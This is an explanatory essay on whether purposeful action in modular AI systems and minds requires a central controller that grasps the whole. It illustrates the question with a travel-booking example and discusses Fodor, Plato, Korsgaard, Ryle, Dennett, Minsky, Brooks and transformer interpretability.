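# Central control and distributed processing in modular AI

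## What are a module, a central controller and a goal-directed system?

Many artificial intelligence systems consist of parts that do separate jobs. A company may connect several language models, one to search and another to write, and a single neural network may contain sub-networks that run only on some inputs. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long disagreed about whether such a system can act for a purpose without one part that represents the whole situation and directs the rest. Psychologists disagree about the same question in people. Badre writes in *Brain Networks for Cognitive Control* that one of the oldest questions in his field is whether the mind and brain contain one executive controller, several, or none.

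An example is a travel-booking system with four parts. The flight part searches timetables and fares, the budget part compares costs with a limit, the calendar part reads the traveller's appointments, and the writing part drafts messages. The traveller has a meeting in Lisbon on Thursday and asks the system to get her there for under 600 euros. It books a Wednesday flight and sends her host the arrival time. Then the host moves the meeting to Tuesday.

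The calendar part records the new date at once, but this alone changes nothing else. The flight now lands a day late, Monday fares are higher and may exceed the limit, and the host has a message with a useless arrival time. Yet every part has done its job correctly: the flight exists, the total is under 600 euros, and the message describes the booking accurately. What in the system has to detect that everything else must change, and how does that information reach the parts that must make the changes?

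### Goal-directed systems

A goal-directed system is one whose behaviour changes with circumstances in ways that keep producing the same outcome. The travel system is goal-directed with respect to the meeting if it responds differently when the date moves, the airline cancels or the fare doubles, and still gets the traveller there each time.

Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, follow the philosopher Ernest Nagel in dividing goal-directedness into two properties. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find that course from many starting points. Their main example is a dung beetle carrying its ball away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal it. The beetle shows plasticity by getting away from the pile wherever it starts, and persistence by continuing after obstacles briefly force it back.

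Both properties concern behaviour alone, so they also apply to a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever on the side it is released, though few people would say the marble has a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, argues that no behavioural definition has managed to exclude the marble, pick out a single goal for each process, and also allow for goals that no longer exist (a salmon may be heading for a stream that has dried up). A system's behaviour is usually compatible with several goals. He thinks that if goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world at all, the best candidate for what goal-directed processes share is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour.

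Other researchers are more sceptical. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal, and that whether the description is meaningful depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines behavioural and mechanistic tests for AI systems and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

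Okasha's proposal that a system is goal-directed only if an inner state represents its goal may well be right for biology, but it is a problem here because it settles by definition whether purposeful action needs such a state. The behavioural definition leaves that question open, and experimenters can make the definition stricter without looking inside the system. Okasha describes a test from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, in which a rat learns to press a lever for a reward and the experimenter then makes the reward unattractive. A rat that keeps pressing is acting out of habit. Dickinson also requires the animal to be able to learn that the food now depends on a different action, but Okasha finds this second requirement too demanding. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) similarly requires a machine to adapt when its actions stop having their usual effects, which excludes a thermostat.

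Both tests apply to the travel system. If the traveller cancels the meeting and the system keeps looking for flights to Lisbon, it was running a routine. If the airline's website starts confirming bookings without issuing tickets, a goal-directed system has to find another way to buy a seat. Passing these tests would still be weak evidence about how the system works internally. Okasha's cautionary example is the Portia spider. Experiments showed that it follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision, although the long detours it makes to reach its prey look planned.

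### Modules

The modern use of "module" in the study of the mind goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. Fodor listed nine typical features of modules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) singles out one, informational encapsulation, as more or less essential. An encapsulated module uses only its inputs and its own stored information, and cannot access information elsewhere in the system. The standard example is a visual illusion in which two equal lines look unequal even after the viewer has measured them. A related feature, inaccessibility, limits the information that leaves a module, so that other parts of the system receive its results but not the steps that led to them.

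The moved meeting shows why it helps to distinguish encapsulation from inaccessibility. If the flight part is encapsulated, it cannot take in the new date. If the budget part is inaccessible, it may return "over the limit" while the other parts cannot find out which cost was responsible or how far over the limit the total is.

Later writers loosened the term. The philosopher Peter Carruthers allows a module to draw on some outside information but not all of it, and others apply the word to any mechanism with a specialised function. For AI, a definition between the extremes is the most useful. In this report, a module is a part that does a specialised job largely on its own, with limited access to the information that other parts hold. Fodor's strict definition would exclude most components that exchange messages freely, while the loosest leaves out limited access, the feature that makes the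 moved meeting a problem.

### Central controllers and selectors

A central controller is a single part that represents the whole situation and the goal, and whose output determines what the other parts do. The travel system would have one if its builders added a planner that received the traveller's request and the results from all four parts, and sent instructions to each part.

In psychology, the nearest counterpart to a central controller is the "central executive" in theories of working memory, the short-term store that people use while they think. *A Working Memory System With Distributed Executive Control* describes the executive in some of these theories as a homunculus, a little person in the head whose own abilities nobody has explained, and replaces it with three interacting components. Zink, Lenartowicz and Markett (2021), in *A new era for executive function research*, call the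 central executive "all-powerful but ill-defined" and report that attempts to pin control down to particular brain regions have brought no breakthrough. The complaint that the controller is unexplained has less force against a planner in software, because an engineer can open the program and see how it works. If the planner is itself a language model, though, the same question arises about what inside that model understands the whole.

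A selector is a part that picks among options by comparing their strengths, without representing what the options are about. In *The basal ganglia*, Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) argue that a central switch is useful because competing systems often need the same limited resource at the same moment, and the switch can settle the conflict. They propose that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, evolved as this switch. *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (2001) represents the strength of each candidate action as a single number, its salience, so the model chooses an action by choosing among these signals.

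Suppose that, after the meeting moves, the budget part proposes keeping the cheap Wednesday ticket with strength 0.6 and the flight part proposes rebooking with strength 0.7. A selector that picks the proposal with the larger number will rebook. It has no representation of Lisbon or the meeting, and it works well only if the numbers already reflect the new date. A selector can therefore be central to a system and make every final decision, yet lack most of what defines a central controller.

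### What being in charge involves

People who say that a part is in charge usually don't distinguish between having the information, representing the goal and having the power to decide. In the travel system, these can be in different places. The calendar part has the most important information, the new date, but can't act on it. The goal may exist only as a saved line of text, "be at the meeting, under 600 euros". The budget part may have the power to block any purchase without having any information about what the purchase is for. Such a system could reject a Monday fare that brings the total to 610 euros, and the traveller would miss her meeting.

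Direction and power can also have separate sources in nature. In the experiments that Babcock and McShea describe, dung beetles steer by polarised light in the sky, and beetles wearing small shields that hide the sky cannot find their way from the pile. The beetle's brain and muscles produce all the movement, but the information about direction comes only from the light, outside the animal. We can explain this without supposing that the sky represents the beetle's goal.

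A habit can produce an action without a goal. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes a framework with two controllers, either of which can produce the action. The habitual controller responds to a stimulus without representing the consequences in detail, and the goal-directed controller responds when outcomes change.

In the scientific literature, "controller" often means something narrower than it seems to. *Neural dynamics of cognitive control* (Zhou, Ochsner and Bassett, 2025) describes controllers as the source of top-down signals, which defines them by their influence. A researcher who locates such a source has found a part that influences others, but still has to show that the same part holds the information or the goal. *Control without Controllers* (Eisenreich, Akaishi and Hayden, 2017) observes that most work on executive control starts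 by assuming specialised and anatomically separate control modules, an assumption that makes it easy to skip this step.

### Where a grasp of the whole might lie

Grasping the whole here means having information about the entire situation and the goal in a form that changes what the system does. This information might be in at least four places.

- **One part.** A planner receives the new date, works out what it means for the flight, the cost and the message, and instructs the other parts.
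- **A shared medium.** All four parts read and write a common itinerary. The calendar part enters "Tuesday", the flight part finds the entry and searches again, and the budget part checks the new fare. The itinerary holds the whole picture and decides nothing.
- **The organisation of the entire system.** There is no planner and no itinerary. The calendar part sends dates to the flight part, which sends fares to the budget part, which sends approved bookings to the writing part. The right changes follow from who is connected to whom.
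- **The designer or training process outside it.** A programmer foresaw that meetings move and wrote a rule: when an appointment changes, cancel the flight and search again. Training can build a similar rule into a network without anyone writing it down.

*Developmental increases in white matter network controllability support a growing diversity*, a study of brain networks, distinguishes between control from outside a system and control that belongs to it. It separately discusses whether control in the brain is localised or spread out. The designer is outside the system, and the planner is inside and localised. The shared itinerary is harder to place, since it is one store but every part does some of the work.

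*A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts a goal that a designer assigns to a machine with the goal-directedness of living things, which compensate for disturbances in ways that preserve their own existence. By that standard, the travel system has no goals of its own. That may be true, but where a goal came from is a separate question from where the system keeps track of the situation. Even if a designer assigned the goal, something in the system still has to keep track of changes, such as the meeting being moved.

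Different locations lead to different failures, so one can test for them. Removing the planner, or wiping the itinerary, should stop all the parts from adjusting together. Cutting one connection in the chain should spoil only some adjustments, so the flight may be right but the message wrong. A rule written in advance should fail when something happens that nobody foresaw. For example, if the host changes the meeting's time and makes it a video call, the rule still books the traveller a new flight to Lisbon, even though she no longer needs to travel.

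### Transformers and how researchers look inside them

The parts of a language model are much harder to see. Most current models are transformers, which process text in the following steps.

1. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers.
2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, in a fixed order.
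3. In each layer an operation called attention moves information between positions. For each token, the model scores the tokens up to that point for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and brings in a mixture of information in those proportions. Given "The meeting is now on Tuesday, so the flight must leave on", attention can carry "Tuesday" forward to the final "on".
4. A second operation, the feed-forward network, then processes each position separately.
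5. Each operation adds its result to the vector that was already there. In symbols, the new vector is h + f(h), where h is the old vector and f(h) is what the operation computed from it.
6. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks the next token on the basis of the scores, appends it, and starts again.

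The running vector in step 5 is the residual stream, and there is one for each token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper on Anthropic's Claude models, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer it encodes little beyond the token's identity, and later layers add their results. So a transformer's design includes something like the common itinerary, but no obvious planner.

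A mixture of experts is a network with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small learned function, called the router, that chooses a few of them to activate for each input. A global workspace is a shared store with limited capacity. Items compete to enter it, and those that succeed become available to all modules at once, which theorists call broadcast.

Mechanistic interpretability investigates what a trained network represents. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes it as an attempt to reverse-engineer how models implement their computations. Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the space of possible residual-stream vectors. To read a representation, they measure how far the current vector points in that direction. To ablate it, they subtract that component and see what stops working. To swap it, they exchange one concept's component with another's and leave the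 rest of the vector unchanged.

In *Verbalizable Representations*, the experimenters asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", their reading method showed "Soccer". They then repeated the task, but replaced the Soccer component at every token position with a Rugby component of equal size, and the model answered "Rugby".

A swap that changes the answer shows that this representation had some influence on the output. Reading alone could not have shown this, because a representation can be present but unused, like the saved request that no other part of the travel system opens. Ablation tests whether the model needs the representation, but its results are harder to interpret. The model may keep working because another part has taken over the job. If much of it fails, the experimenters may have removed something that many processes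 need but that directs none of them. For example, unplugging the computer stops the travel system from rebooking the flight, even though the power supply doesn't direct the rebooking.

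## Why would purposeful action need one part that grasps the whole?

Every part of the travel system did its job, but the traveller was still going to miss her meeting. The obvious fix is to add a planner that keeps track of the whole trip and tells the other parts what to do. Philosophers have suggested something similar for the human mind. Plato held that reason should rule the soul because only reason knows what is good for the whole soul. Fodor doubted that a mind made only of modules could form sensible beliefs. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary moral philosopher, argues that a movement counts as a person's own action only if it comes from the person as a whole.

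It is easy to read the three as giving one argument, which would run like this:

1. A system acts for a purpose only if it changes what it does when circumstances affect that purpose.
2. Nobody can list in advance every fact that might affect the purpose, and how much one fact matters depends on the others.
3. So, in purposeful action, any consideration must be able to bear on any other.
4. A module has limited access to the information that other parts hold, so no module can meet this requirement alone.
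5. Considerations can bear on one another only if a single part holds them together.
6. So a system that acts for a purpose needs one part, not itself a module, that holds all the considerations together.
7. That part's conclusions make no difference unless the other parts follow them.
8. So the part must also direct the others, which makes it a central controller.

None of the three philosophers sets out the argument this way, and each supports only some of it. Step 3 is the integration requirement, and step 6 is the single-part claim. Getting from one to the other requires step 5, which is a substantial claim about how systems must work. People who accept the integration requirement often treat the single-part claim as a restatement of it.

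The argument also doesn't apply to everything with a goal. A dung beetle steers its ball away from the pile using polarised light and needs little other information, so step 2 is more or less false for beetles. Step 2 does hold for the travel system, because a strike, a lost passport or a funeral could change what it ought to do.

### Integration without a single part

A small example shows that step 5 can fail. Suppose the trip to Lisbon needs a flight at 240 euros, a hotel at 290 and a train at 40. The flight part passes 240 to a hotel part, which adds its own cost and passes 530 to a train part. The train part adds 40 and passes 570 to the budget part, which approves the trip because the total is under the limit of 600. If any one price rose by more than 30 euros, the budget part would reject the trip. The decision therefore depends on all three costs together, but no part ever has all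 three, and the budget part has only the total, with no record that the trip includes a hotel.

Someone who wants a planner can fairly reply that costs are an easy case because they always combine by addition. If the host turns the meeting into a video call, all three prices stop mattering at once, and a running total can't represent that. The builders could add a special message for video calls, and another for strikes, but they would never finish. Twenty considerations form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes, any of which might call for a different response. It is far more practical to bring the considerations together in one place and work out their combined effect.

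Bringing considerations together in one place is sound engineering advice, but that place could be a shared itinerary that every part reads and none controls. To establish the need for a central planner, someone would also have to show that the place must be a part that understands those considerations.

### Fodor on how beliefs depend on one another

The best case for the integration requirement comes from Fodor's account of belief. He thought that modules handle perception and language, while separate "central" systems form beliefs and make decisions (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jerry A. Fodor*). In *The Modularity of Mind*, he argues that the central systems are probably not modules. Psychologists knew little about how people arrive at beliefs, so he reasoned from how scientists confirm hypotheses, the case philosophers had studied most closely. He argued that scientific confirmation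 is isotropic (any belief may be relevant to any hypothesis) and Quinean (how well a hypothesis is supported depends on the whole system of beliefs), and that ordinary belief is probably the same.

Confirmation is isotropic if evidence for a belief can come from anywhere. Fodor's example was that botany might constrain astronomy, if someone could find the connection. The extinction of the dinosaurs is a real case, in which evidence came from something nobody would have listed as relevant, the chemistry of clay. In 1980 a group that included the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, reported that a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction contains unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in meteorites. They concluded that an asteroid had struck.

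Confirmation is Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, if the support for a belief depends on the whole body of beliefs around it. Suppose the traveller gets an email saying that the meeting is now on Tuesday. If she believes it, she must also believe that the printed programme is out of date and that the host forgot to mention the change on the phone yesterday. If she doesn't, she has to explain who sent the email and how that person knew about the meeting. She compares two complete stories, and the better one fits more of what she already believes with fewer strained explanations. Isotropy concerns which facts can count as evidence, while the Quinean property concerns how much they count.

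Fodor thought this was a problem for the idea of the mind as a computer. In *The Trouble with Psychological Darwinism* (1998), an essay for the London Review of Books, he explains that computation as Alan Turing conceived it is local. A machine can infer "John swims" from "John swims and Mary drinks" by the form of the sentence, without any information about John or what else is true. But a sentence's form doesn't show whether believing it would simplify the traveller's overall picture, because that depends on the rest of the picture. Fodor therefore suspected that local computation could explain modules and not much else. In 1983 he had advised psychologists to greet good arguments against modularity "with considerable gloom", because modules might be the only part of the mind they had a serious hope of understanding.

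Part of his evidence in 1998 was that computers had no common sense. Language models have considerably weakened that evidence, but the point about belief still stands because it concerns what good reasoning involves, not which machines can do it.

Psychologists had already questioned whether real people reason like this. Morton (1985), in *Too little and too latent*, a commentary on Fodor's book, says he cannot find in his own belief system the integrity that Fodor credits to his. Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work*, objects that Fodor models everyday thought on the achievements of science, a standard that common sense does not reach. Both objections still allow a weaker integration requirement. To get to Lisbon, the traveller needs news of the strike to be able to affect her choice of flight, even if her beliefs are not perfectly consistent.

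Fodor's comparison with science also weakens the case for one part that grasps the whole, a consequence he overlooked. No scientist knows all of science. An astronomer who might learn something from botany generally knows little botany, and the Alvarez group combined people with different training. If science is the clearest example of isotropic and Quinean belief, then the clearest example of integration is a system in which no single part holds all the knowledge. Individual scientists must understand particular connections, such as the one between iridium and asteroids, but a different person can understand each one.

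### The frame problem

An example from robotics shows how hard integration is. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe actions in formal logic and found that they had to state everything an action leaves unchanged. Booking a flight changes the balance of a bank account but not the traveller's name, the price of the hotel or the capital of Portugal, and a machine that reasons strictly from its axioms will not assume any of this. With 20 possible actions and 500 facts, the programmer may need close to 10,000 statements about what stays the same. This is the original form of the frame problem. Logicians have since found compact ways to write such statements.

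Fodor used the name for the broader problem of how a system, when something changes, finds the beliefs it should reconsider without going through all of them. Hayes later complained that this was a different problem altogether. The moved meeting affects the flight, the fare and the message to the host, and it may affect the traveller's arrangements for her dog. It doesn't affect the exchange rate she gets, unless she planned to change money on Wednesday. Checking every belief would take too long, and a fixed list of beliefs to check would leave out the arrangements for the dog.

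The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty in 1984 with a story about robots. A robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out, but fails to work out that this will also bring the bomb, which is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions before acting. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. They build a third that sorts the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones, and it is still outside the room, identifying thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

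Each of Dennett's robots has a single reasoner with access to everything the robot has recorded, and that reasoner is the part that fails. The frame problem, which writers sometimes use to argue for a central controller, therefore arises even with one. Putting all the information in one part lets any fact bear on any other, but it doesn't pick out the facts that matter. A planner in the travel system would have the same trouble with the dog. Some theorists think a global workspace does better, because many specialised parts can check the same information for relevance at once.

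### Plato's case for a ruling part

Unlike Fodor, Plato gives an explicit reason for locating the grasp of the whole in one part. In Book IV of *The Republic* he divides the soul into reason, appetite and spirit, which is the source of anger and pride. He argues for the division with the example of a thirsty man who refuses to drink. Plato thinks one thing cannot both pursue and refuse the same object in the same respect at the same time, so he concludes that one part of the man urges him to drink and another, which calculates, holds him back.

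In *The Republic*, Plato gives each part of the soul its own work, as each class has in a well-run city. He argues that reason should rule because it is wise and has the care of the whole soul, with spirit as its subject and ally. He later says that a person is wise because of this small ruling part, which knows what benefits each of the three parts and the whole.

Plato's discussion of thirst explains why appetite couldn't have this knowledge. Thirst, considered simply as thirst, is a desire for drink, not for good drink or a healthy amount of it, so the possibility that the water is contaminated does nothing to restrain it. Spirit does somewhat better, since it can hold on to reason's instructions about what to fear despite the pull of pain and pleasure, but it doesn't work out those instructions itself. Only reason can weigh everything. The budget part in the travel system resembles Plato's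 thirst because it compares totals with a limit, and it will treat 610 euros like any other sum above 600, whatever the purpose of the trip.

Plato says the same of cities, writing that the whole city is wise because of the knowledge in its smallest class, the rulers. This is a pure form of the single-part claim, since it explains a property of the whole by a property of one part.

Another argument, in Book I, doesn't require a ruler. Socrates points out that even a gang of thieves will achieve nothing if its members keep cheating one another. He then applies this to a single person, whom injustice makes "incapable of action because he is not at unity with himself" (Benjamin Jowett's translation). The thieves have to deal fairly with each other, but the example works just as well if they have no chief. Plato combines the two ideas in Book IV, where he describes injustice as a kind of civil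 war in which one part revolts against the whole soul to seize a rule that doesn't belong to it, so that the unity from Book I becomes obedience to the rightful ruler.

Plato argues that purposeful action needs one part that grasps the whole. His argument works if every part except reason is as narrow as thirst, which responds only to drink. But he also says that in a temperate person all three parts agree that reason should rule, and it is hard to see how a part that narrow could agree to anything. If appetite can understand enough to agree, reason is not the only part that can consider something besides its own object.

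Plato asks which part should rule if a person is to live well, which is a different question from what a system needs in order to pursue goals. In Book VIII of the Republic, he describes a man ruled by the love of money, whose reason calculates how to get more. Plato thinks this man is badly off, but the man pursues his goal persistently and adapts to obstacles. So a part can organise a person's behaviour effectively without knowing what is good for the whole person.

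### Fodor's community of computers

The most quoted argument that someone must be in charge of the mind comes from Fodor's 1998 review of Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works* and Henry Plotkin's *Evolution in Mind*, which both present the mind as mostly a collection of modules. The moon looks bigger near the horizon than overhead, even to people who know that its size hasn't changed. Fodor asks who the "I" is that knows better than his visual module, and how it uses astronomy to correct what he sees. If a community of computers lives in his head, he writes, "there had also better be somebody who is in charge", and it had better be him.

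The moon example shows that a belief about astronomy can be integrated with the output of vision and override it. Fodor adds that he cannot see how a module could do the integrating, and he cites Kant's view that integration is a large part of what turns information into knowledge. These points support the integration requirement. But Fodor introduces the further idea that somebody is in charge in a joke, and he gives no argument for it. He describes what corrects the error as a "presumably global" computational process, and a process can be global because many parts take part in it. Assigning the integration to a single "I" also raises the old objection that the "I" would need parts of its own and someone in charge of them.

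Fifteen years earlier, in *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor himself had pointed out that nobody can tell from a system's inputs and outputs whether it is one basic mechanism or several smaller ones put together. Two machines may both add numbers correctly, one in a single operation and the other in many steps. By the same reasoning, Fodor's ending up with the right belief about the moon cannot show whether one part of him corrected the error or several did so together.

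He made a further argument in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), a book-length reply to Pinker. One chapter draws heavily on the 1998 essay, as Collins notes in a review. The argument concerns how problems reach the modules meant to solve them. Suppose the host writes, "I'm in Porto on Wednesday, so could we do Tuesday?" This message should go to the calendar part and, at least at first, not to the budget part. Something has to recognise what kind of message it is before any module starts work on it.

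The builders might install a single sorter that receives every message. That sorter handles travel dates, prices and everything else, so it is less specialised than any of the parts it serves. Or they might give each part its own sorter, one that recognises dates and another that recognises prices. But then something must determine which messages each sorter receives. If every sorter receives everything, each takes in a wider range of inputs than the part it serves. If another device filters the messages first, the same question arises about that device. Eventually the system needs something that takes in more than any specialist does, so a mind made only of specialists is impossible.

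One solution is to let the senses determine which module handles an input, and this works well for some modules. Light reaches the eyes and not the ears, so nothing has to decide that vision should handle it. Fodor replied that this cannot work for many of the modules his opponents proposed. Their favourite was a module for detecting cheats, people who take a benefit in a social exchange without giving what is required in return. No colour, shape or sound distinguishes situations in which someone might cheat. Recognising that two people have made a bargain takes a lot of general knowledge, and something must recognise the bargain before the cheat-detecting module can start.

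Fodor did not persuade his opponents. *In defense of massive modularity* (Sperber, 2001) argues that the mind is modular more or less throughout, a thesis Sperber himself calls extremist. Pinker replies that he was claiming specialisation of the kind found in bodily organs, which don't have to be sealed off from each other, so the limits of Fodor's encapsulated modules don't apply to his claim.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that some part receives a wide range of inputs, which falls short of showing that a part grasps the whole. A clerk in a sorting office handles every letter in the city but reads only the addresses. The example of the cheats supports Fodor better than the post office does, because the sorting itself takes understanding. Still, a part that recognises a bargain need not represent what the person is trying to achieve that day, and it need not direct anything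 once it has passed the problem on. Fodor has argued for something general at the point of entry, but it remains an assumption that any part is in charge.

### Korsgaard on acting as a whole

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard asks what makes a movement a person's own action, such as a wink, rather than something that happens in her, such as an eyelid twitch.

Kohler (2021) sets out Korsgaard's conditions for action, which animals can also meet. An action is an intelligent movement, one that responds to the animal's representation of the world, as when a bat chases an insect it perceives as food. The animal changes the world by changing itself, and it changes itself directly, as a person does when she raises her arm. Action therefore requires self-determination. Berdini calls this an authorship view of agency, which needs an account of how a person's psychology must be organised for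 an action to be genuinely hers.

According to Korsgaard, a movement is a person's own action only if it comes from her as a whole and not from something in her. If a craving alone moves her hand towards a cigarette, the craving has produced the movement, much as a muscle spasm produces a twitch. For the movement to be her own, she has to be something more than the craving and to have adopted it as a reason to act. Korsgaard writes that when a person deliberates, it is as if there were something over and above all her incentives that chooses among them, and this is the person herself.

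Although this sounds very like a central controller, she goes on to say that a person who decides must "operate as a whole, as something over and above your parts". The whole person does the choosing. If we added another part to do it, however wise, we would still have to explain why that part's movements were the person's own when the craving's were not.

Korsgaard contrasts two pictures of the soul. In the Combat Model, reason and passion are rival forces, and the stronger one produces the action. She objects that the person herself then seems to be at most a spectator of the fight. In the Constitutional Model, which she takes from Plato's comparison of the soul with a city, appetite makes proposals, reason decides whether to act on them, and the action belongs to the person because it came about through this procedure. Likewise, a city goes to war when its members follow their procedure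 for deciding to, not when a soldier crosses the border on his own initiative, even if he commands its best troops.

For Korsgaard, a person's unity requires a constitution that all the parts follow, not a ruling part. Reason does rule in her account, but its authority comes from the constitution, and she says that a person identifies with the constitution and not with reason alone. Reason also rules by a procedure, which tests whether the person could will the principle of a proposed action as a universal law. To conclude from this that purposeful action needs one part that grasps the whole, one would have to show that only a single part could carry out such a procedure. Korsgaard does not try to show that, and in parliaments many members carry out procedures together.

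Plato's tyrant, whom Korsgaard also discusses, shows that a soul can be ruled by one part and still be far from unified. In Book IX of the *Republic*, a single lust takes over the tyrannical person's soul and makes everything else serve it. Few people have a more centralised psychology, yet Plato and Korsgaard both regard the tyrant as a caricature of a unified person.

Korsgaard requires more of an agent than goal-directedness, so she would not call the travel system one, but her distinction still applies to it. Suppose the builders add no planner but give all four parts a rule that no message may go to the host until the calendar, flight and budget parts have confirmed the same date. If the writing part sends a message early, the fault is in that part, but if the message goes out after all three confirmations, it is fair to say that the system sent it. The rule gives the system a modest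 kind of unity with no part in charge. It does not help if the host turns the meeting into a video call, because the three parts can all confirm Tuesday and the traveller will still get a ticket she doesn't need. A city's assembly can meet and change its laws when they fail to cover a new situation, but the travel system would need some way to detect that its rule no longer fits.

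## How could a system pursue a purpose without such a part?

A planner that understands the whole trip would probably get the traveller to Lisbon, but the planner is also made of parts. If the flight, budget, calendar and writing parts can't act sensibly together without something that understands the whole, it is hard to see how the planner's own parts could.

### The regress objection

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) raised a similar problem for what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that a person who acts intelligently always first considers a rule about what to do and then follows it. On this view, a chef has to recite the recipe to himself before he can cook. Ryle objected that considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. A man who sees someone drowning has to think of a rule about rescue and not a recipe or a principle of logic. If picking the right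 rule takes intelligence, then according to the legend he must first consider a rule for picking rules, and before that another rule for picking that one, and so on without end, so he could never act.

The same reasoning applies to a central controller. When the host moves the meeting, the planner has to identify the email as relevant, ignore what is irrelevant, and work out how the change affects the flight. That looks like purposeful activity. If all purposeful activity needs a part that understands the whole task and directs the other parts, then the planner needs a smaller planner inside it, which needs another, and so on.

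According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Fodor admitted in 1975 that he would be "in trouble" if Ryle was right to object to mechanistic answers in psychology, and he replied at length. The philosopher Julia Tanney argues that the replies fail. In a 1968 article, Fodor had imagined a little man in the head who ties a person's shoes by looking up the instructions in a library. He argued that the regress of little men inside little men stops if the instructions eventually break the job into steps simple enough for the nervous system to carry out directly. Daniel Dennett made the same argument in the 1970s. He said psychologists could put a clever little man in the head if they then replaced him with a committee of stupider ones, and each of those with stupider ones still, until a simple machine could do the work of any member.

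I think this reply succeeds, and it is hard to deny given how computers work. A pocket calculator multiplies correctly even though each of its circuits only combines a few electrical signals. So engineers can also build a planner from simple parts.

The reply creates a problem for anyone who thinks a planner is necessary. If the planner consists of simple operations, none of which represents the trip, then parts that don't represent the whole can, in the right arrangement, respond to everything that matters about it. The single-part claim rules this out. A defender could limit the claim to large components, such as the flight part, and exempt the operations inside a planner, but would then need to explain why a component's size matters. Without that explanation, a planner may be a design that works well, but it hasn't been shown to be necessary.

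Ryle also thought that people look for the wrong kind of thing when they look for the mind. He described a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices, and then asks where the University is. The University is the way everything he has seen is organised. Someone who inspects all four parts of the travel system and asks which one has the purpose of reaching Lisbon may be making the same mistake. Oxford does also have a vice-chancellor, and how much she directs the colleges is a question of fact. The visitor could reasonably look for such a person, but he would be wrong to infer from the University's existence that there must be one.

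### Minds without a headquarters

Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* (1991) attacks the idea of a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner audience, which he calls the Cartesian Theater. His *Précis of Consciousness Explained* (1993) summarises his alternative, in which many specialist circuits work in parallel and produce fragmentary drafts of what is going on. Most have a brief effect and disappear, while some go on to play further roles. A person's thinking seems to run in a single sequence because one coalition of specialists succeeds another. This model resembles Pandemonium, an early AI program by Oliver Selfridge, which Dennett describes in Edge's *Intuition Pumps* as a crowd of semi-independent demons that all jump up and down when a problem arises.

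According to Dennett, design keeps the demons from producing chaos. Evolution supplied some of that design, and people add more through habits and what they learn from their culture, above all in language. On this view, much of what looks like the work of an inner ruler happened earlier, while the system was being shaped. That is plausible for familiar situations but less so for new ones. Dennett was also writing about consciousness, and a brain without an inner audience could still have a part that directs its behavior.

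In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gives a more detailed account of how simple parts could divide up a task. He imagines a child's tower-building as the work of an agent called Builder. Builder starts another agent, Add, which calls on Find to locate a block, Get to pick it up and Put to place it on top. Each of these relies on simpler agents for seeing and moving. Builder itself only switches other agents on and off, so the knowledge of how to build a tower belongs to the whole system of agents, not to Builder alone.

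Minsky also needed a way to settle conflicts, because the same child might want to knock the tower down or go and eat. He proposed that when an agent's subordinates conflict for long, the agent weakens relative to its rivals and one of them takes over, so no judge has to understand the dispute. In the travel system, a long conflict between the flight part and the budget part would weaken the whole Lisbon project until another task took over, perhaps filing last month's receipts. This prevents paralysis, but the traveller misses her meeting, so something else has to make sure that the important project wins. Minsky's book is also a collection of sketches of how a mind might work without a ruler, and it offers little evidence that any mind does work that way.

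### Robots that use the world as their model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built working examples. In the 1980s most mobile robots built a map from sensor data, planned a route on it and then moved. Brooks instead divided his robots' control systems into layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour. In one early robot, the lowest layer steered away from anything the sonar detected, the second made the robot wander by choosing a random heading every few seconds, and the third picked out distant places and headed for them. When the third layer was active, it replaced the random heading with its own, while the lowest layer kept avoiding obstacles.

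Brooks defended this approach in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990) had already described a good example, his robot Herbert, which collected drink cans from offices. Herbert's hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and its arm pulled back whenever the hand held something. No part sent a message that the robot had found a can, so if a person put a can in Herbert's hand, the robot would carry on as if it had picked the can up itself. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps looking at the room doesn't need to rely on a remembered picture that could go out of date.

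*Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes Brooks's later reply to critics who thought he rejected all representation. He said he had allowed partial models of the world but had rejected explicit representations of goals. His rejection of explicit goals matters more to the question of purpose. Herbert reliably gathered cans from different starting points, so it passes a simple behavioural test for having a goal, even though no component represented the goal of gathering cans.

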